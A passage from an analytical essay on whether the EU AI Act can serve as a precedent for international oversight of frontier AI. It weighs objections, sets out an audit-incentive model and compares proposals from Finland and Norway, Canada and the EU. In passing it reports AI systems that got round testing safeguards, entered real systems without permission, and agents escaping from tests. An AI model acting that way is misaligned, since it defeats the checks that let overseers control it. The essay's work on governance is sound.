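A more modest precedent would not require a new body. Christoph argues that if the EU's enforcement produces useful information about compliance that also applies in other jurisdictions, regulators there can build on it. A small country could then rely on an evaluation that the Commission has already paid for. Much of this information is confidential, though, so the Commission and the developers would first have to agree on what the Commission could share.

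### Objections to the precedent

#### The EU already had a court, a budget and a market

The AI Act gave new tasks to institutions that had existed for decades. The Commission could reassign existing officials, rely on a court whose judgments national courts respect, and exclude products from a market of about 450 million people. A new global body would start with none of these advantages, and its members could withhold their contributions when they disagreed with it.

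The EU's own origins are the best evidence that a court and a budget need not exist before a supranational regulator does. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed pooling coal and steel production in May 1950. Within about two and a half years, a single treaty had given six countries an executive that could fine companies, a tax on production to pay for it, and a court to review its decisions. But the six were neighbours that had just fought a war, and the United States supported their plan, whereas a treaty on AI would need rivals to agree.

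A global body could also rely on its members to enforce its standards by restricting access to their markets. In civil aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards and audits how well countries apply them. The EU and the United States make their own assessments and restrict airlines from countries that fall short. An AI body could similarly publish its findings on a model and leave it to members to bar the model. This would work only if enough large markets took part and acted on findings that hurt their own companies.

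#### The member states gave up little

Most of the developers the Commission supervises are American or Chinese, so the Portuguese and Austrian governments, for example, lost very little when the Commission gained power over Google. On this view, the AI Act shows, unsurprisingly, that states will delegate control over other countries' companies.

The objection is largely right, but it overlooks two things the member states gave up. France and Germany lost the power to shield Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and all 27 lost the power to shield any frontier developer that later emerges on their territory. The small loss of power is also an argument for a global body, because most of the world's governments are in the same position as Portugal or Austria and would give up little by joining. Together they would represent a very large market, but they would not bring the leading laboratories with them.

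#### Security uses stayed national

The member states kept military and national-security uses out of the AI Act. Governments are likely to care most about these uses, so a global body with the same exclusion might never see the models they compete over hardest.

Limited inspection can still be useful. Euratom's inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material since the Community's early years without any right to inspect French weapons. In the five recognised nuclear powers, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that verifies nuclear material worldwide, inspects only what those states offer. The analogy with AI is imperfect because the same model can serve both a bank and an army. But a body restricted to commercial models could still examine the ones most criminals and terrorists can access, without asking a government for its secrets.

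#### The host states never consented

The United States had no vote on the AI Act, and no American government has agreed to the Commission's power over American developers. The precedent therefore provides little evidence about whether the countries that host the leading laboratories would accept supranational oversight.

A defender of the EU's approach can reply that the consent of the developers' home governments was unnecessary. American developers signed the code and answered the Commission's questions while their government objected to international rules. For products sold in Europe, the companies' own interest was enough to make them cooperate.

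Market access gives the Commission much less influence over research done before a product exists, and none over a model that a host government has closed to foreigners, as the US did in June. An international body can oversee products without the host states, but it needs them to oversee development reliably. Their absence is therefore the most serious of the four objections, because several of the dangers that governments now want it to watch for, such as agents escaping from tests, arise during development.

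### A cautionary tale or an unfinished experiment

Many critics see the AI Act as an example for other countries to avoid. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US vice-president JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the next stage of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

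These critics can point to the delay of the high-risk rules under the Digital Omnibus. The delay is a good reason for treaty drafters not to set dates before someone has worked out how companies can comply. But the delayed rules belong to the part of the Act that relies on national authorities. The rules on general-purpose models took effect on time, with a code that explained them, and Draghi did not ask for them to be paused. Nobody has yet shown how much the rules on general-purpose models cost developers or how much harm they prevent.

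Other critics think the EU has been too timid. The November letter to EU leaders, for example, calls for full enforcement and checks on what developers declare. According to Uuk, the letter gives computation and test results as examples of what to check, and argues that its proposals would benefit European companies.

Burnat and Davidson's paper helps to explain why such checks matter. In their mathematical model, an AI company decides how far to open itself to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The business customer that uses its product decides how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish the company only for harm that somebody can prove, so the penalty the company expects is roughly:

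expected penalty = size of penalty × probability of harm × (evidence from the company and its customer + evidence from independent audits)

The company controls part of the evidence, and a customer that cannot easily switch suppliers has little reason to seek more evidence. Without independent audits, the company's best strategy is to meet the minimum documentation standard and spend less on safety than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

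The worked example starts from a product that would cause harm with a probability of 60 percent if the company took no precautions. With a dependent customer and no independent audits, the company reduces this to 37 percent. If the customer can switch more easily, the figure falls to 27 percent. In this example, strong audit rights reduce it to zero even if the customer remains dependent. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real company. Independent audits reduce the risk because they produce evidence that the company cannot withhold. In the model, credible incident reports to the regulator are another source of such evidence.

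The Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 but has announced no evaluation so far. The second group of critics therefore has the better argument about general-purpose models. Nobody can tell whether the law's main safeguard works until the Commission uses it, and an unused power to inspect would be a poor precedent for other countries.

### Three proposals for international oversight

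The idea of a global body predates the Commission's powers. In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The industry's proposals had changed by the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international standards, and Altman suggested an international testing forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the summit lunch produced no binding commitments.

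Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the companies' offer only if public officials and civil society helped set the standards and someone could enforce them. The three main proposals from governments leave enforcement unresolved. The table compares these proposals, as they stood in early December 2026, with the conditions under which the Commission works.

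| Condition | Commission under the AI Act | Finnish and Norwegian call | Canada's Technology Stability Board | Global pact sought by the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding decisions on developers | Yes | Not in the text | None announced | Depends on the terms |
| A court to review decisions | Yes | Not in the text | None announced | Only inside the EU |
| Secure funding | EU budget | Not in the text | None announced | Only inside the EU |
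| A market to withhold | Yes | The signatories' own, if they choose to use them | Its members' own, if they choose to use them | The EU's, and those of any partners |
| Consent of the states that host the leading laboratories | No | No | Not so far | No, since the US is opposed |

#### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with leaders and ministers from 18 other countries and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), available on the Finnish president's website, refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with sufficient access, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members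 to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

The wording is cautious. To "explore" an institution commits nobody to founding one, and to "enable verification" could mean anything from publishing test methods to inspecting a laboratory. The difference is crucial under Burnat and Davidson's model because, of the two, only inspection would add evidence that a company does not control.

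The United States, China, France and the UK were not among the original signatories. Only eight EU member states signed in their own names, and von der Leyen's signature cannot commit the other 19 to a new treaty. However, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the country's coming G20 presidency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

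The initiative has more technical support than the table shows. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU all belong to the international network that develops evaluation methods, so a new institution could begin with work they already share. It would also have to set thresholds. Those based on capability would stay relevant longer than the EU's computation threshold, but states would then argue about the test results.

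Follow-up has so far produced more cooperation between governments but no institution. On 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in a declaration in Paris. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes it as a pledge to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Three days later, the UK and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on subjects including AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026).

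#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has changed its position quickly. In June 2025 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would not pursue comprehensive regulation on its own, according to *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025). A year later the American export order cut off Anthropic's newest models. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the world's dependence on a few models to the links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis, The Next Web reported in *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

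In September 2026 Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board. Solomon told reporters that the body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had discussed the plan with his G7 counterparts and other G20 countries.

Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 founded it in 2009, and its members include both the United States and China. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital. A similar board for AI could name the models that pose a systemic risk and leave each member to impose duties on the companies. Members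 would give up little sovereignty, so American or Chinese membership is less unlikely than under a treaty with an inspectorate.

Solomon's description fits a testing laboratory better than the Financial Stability Board, which Carney cited. The board does not inspect banks or approve financial products before they go on sale. Testing a model before release requires access to it, which would be voluntary unless national laws compelled developers to grant it. Canada has not said publicly which of the two it has in mind. If it wants a testing body, the UK's AI Security Institute is a closer precedent than the Financial Stability Board or the AI Office.

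Canada's commitment is also somewhat uncertain. When reporters asked whether the country was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, according to *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026). By 3 December he sounded more urgent, saying that somebody had to set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The November letter to EU leaders calls for the EU to support the board. EU support would be sensible for both sides, because the Commission could supply the legal access to models that such a board would lack.

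#### The EU's push for a global pact

The EU is pursuing an agreement of its own through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argues that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to recur. The main obstacle is the United States, which was rejecting any push to regulate AI while other countries called for more oversight at the UN in September (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

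Brussels hopes that American politics will help. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time.

A pact between the United States and the EU is less likely than it may seem, because the president conducts negotiations with other countries and the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority. Congress could pass rules that resemble the EU's, but if the president vetoed them, it would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Similar rules on both sides might still achieve much of what a pact would. If the Commission and an American regulator accepted each other's evaluations, developers could avoid paying for a second one,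 which would give them a reason to support the arrangement in Washington.

The EU enters these talks with a law already in force that covers the leading developers' products, which Canada, Finland and Norway cannot offer by themselves. A pact could extend the law's reach to models that companies never sell in Europe, but only if the governments that host them agree. If the talks fail, the Commission will keep its existing powers, while supporters of the other two proposals would be left with voluntary promises and their own national laws.
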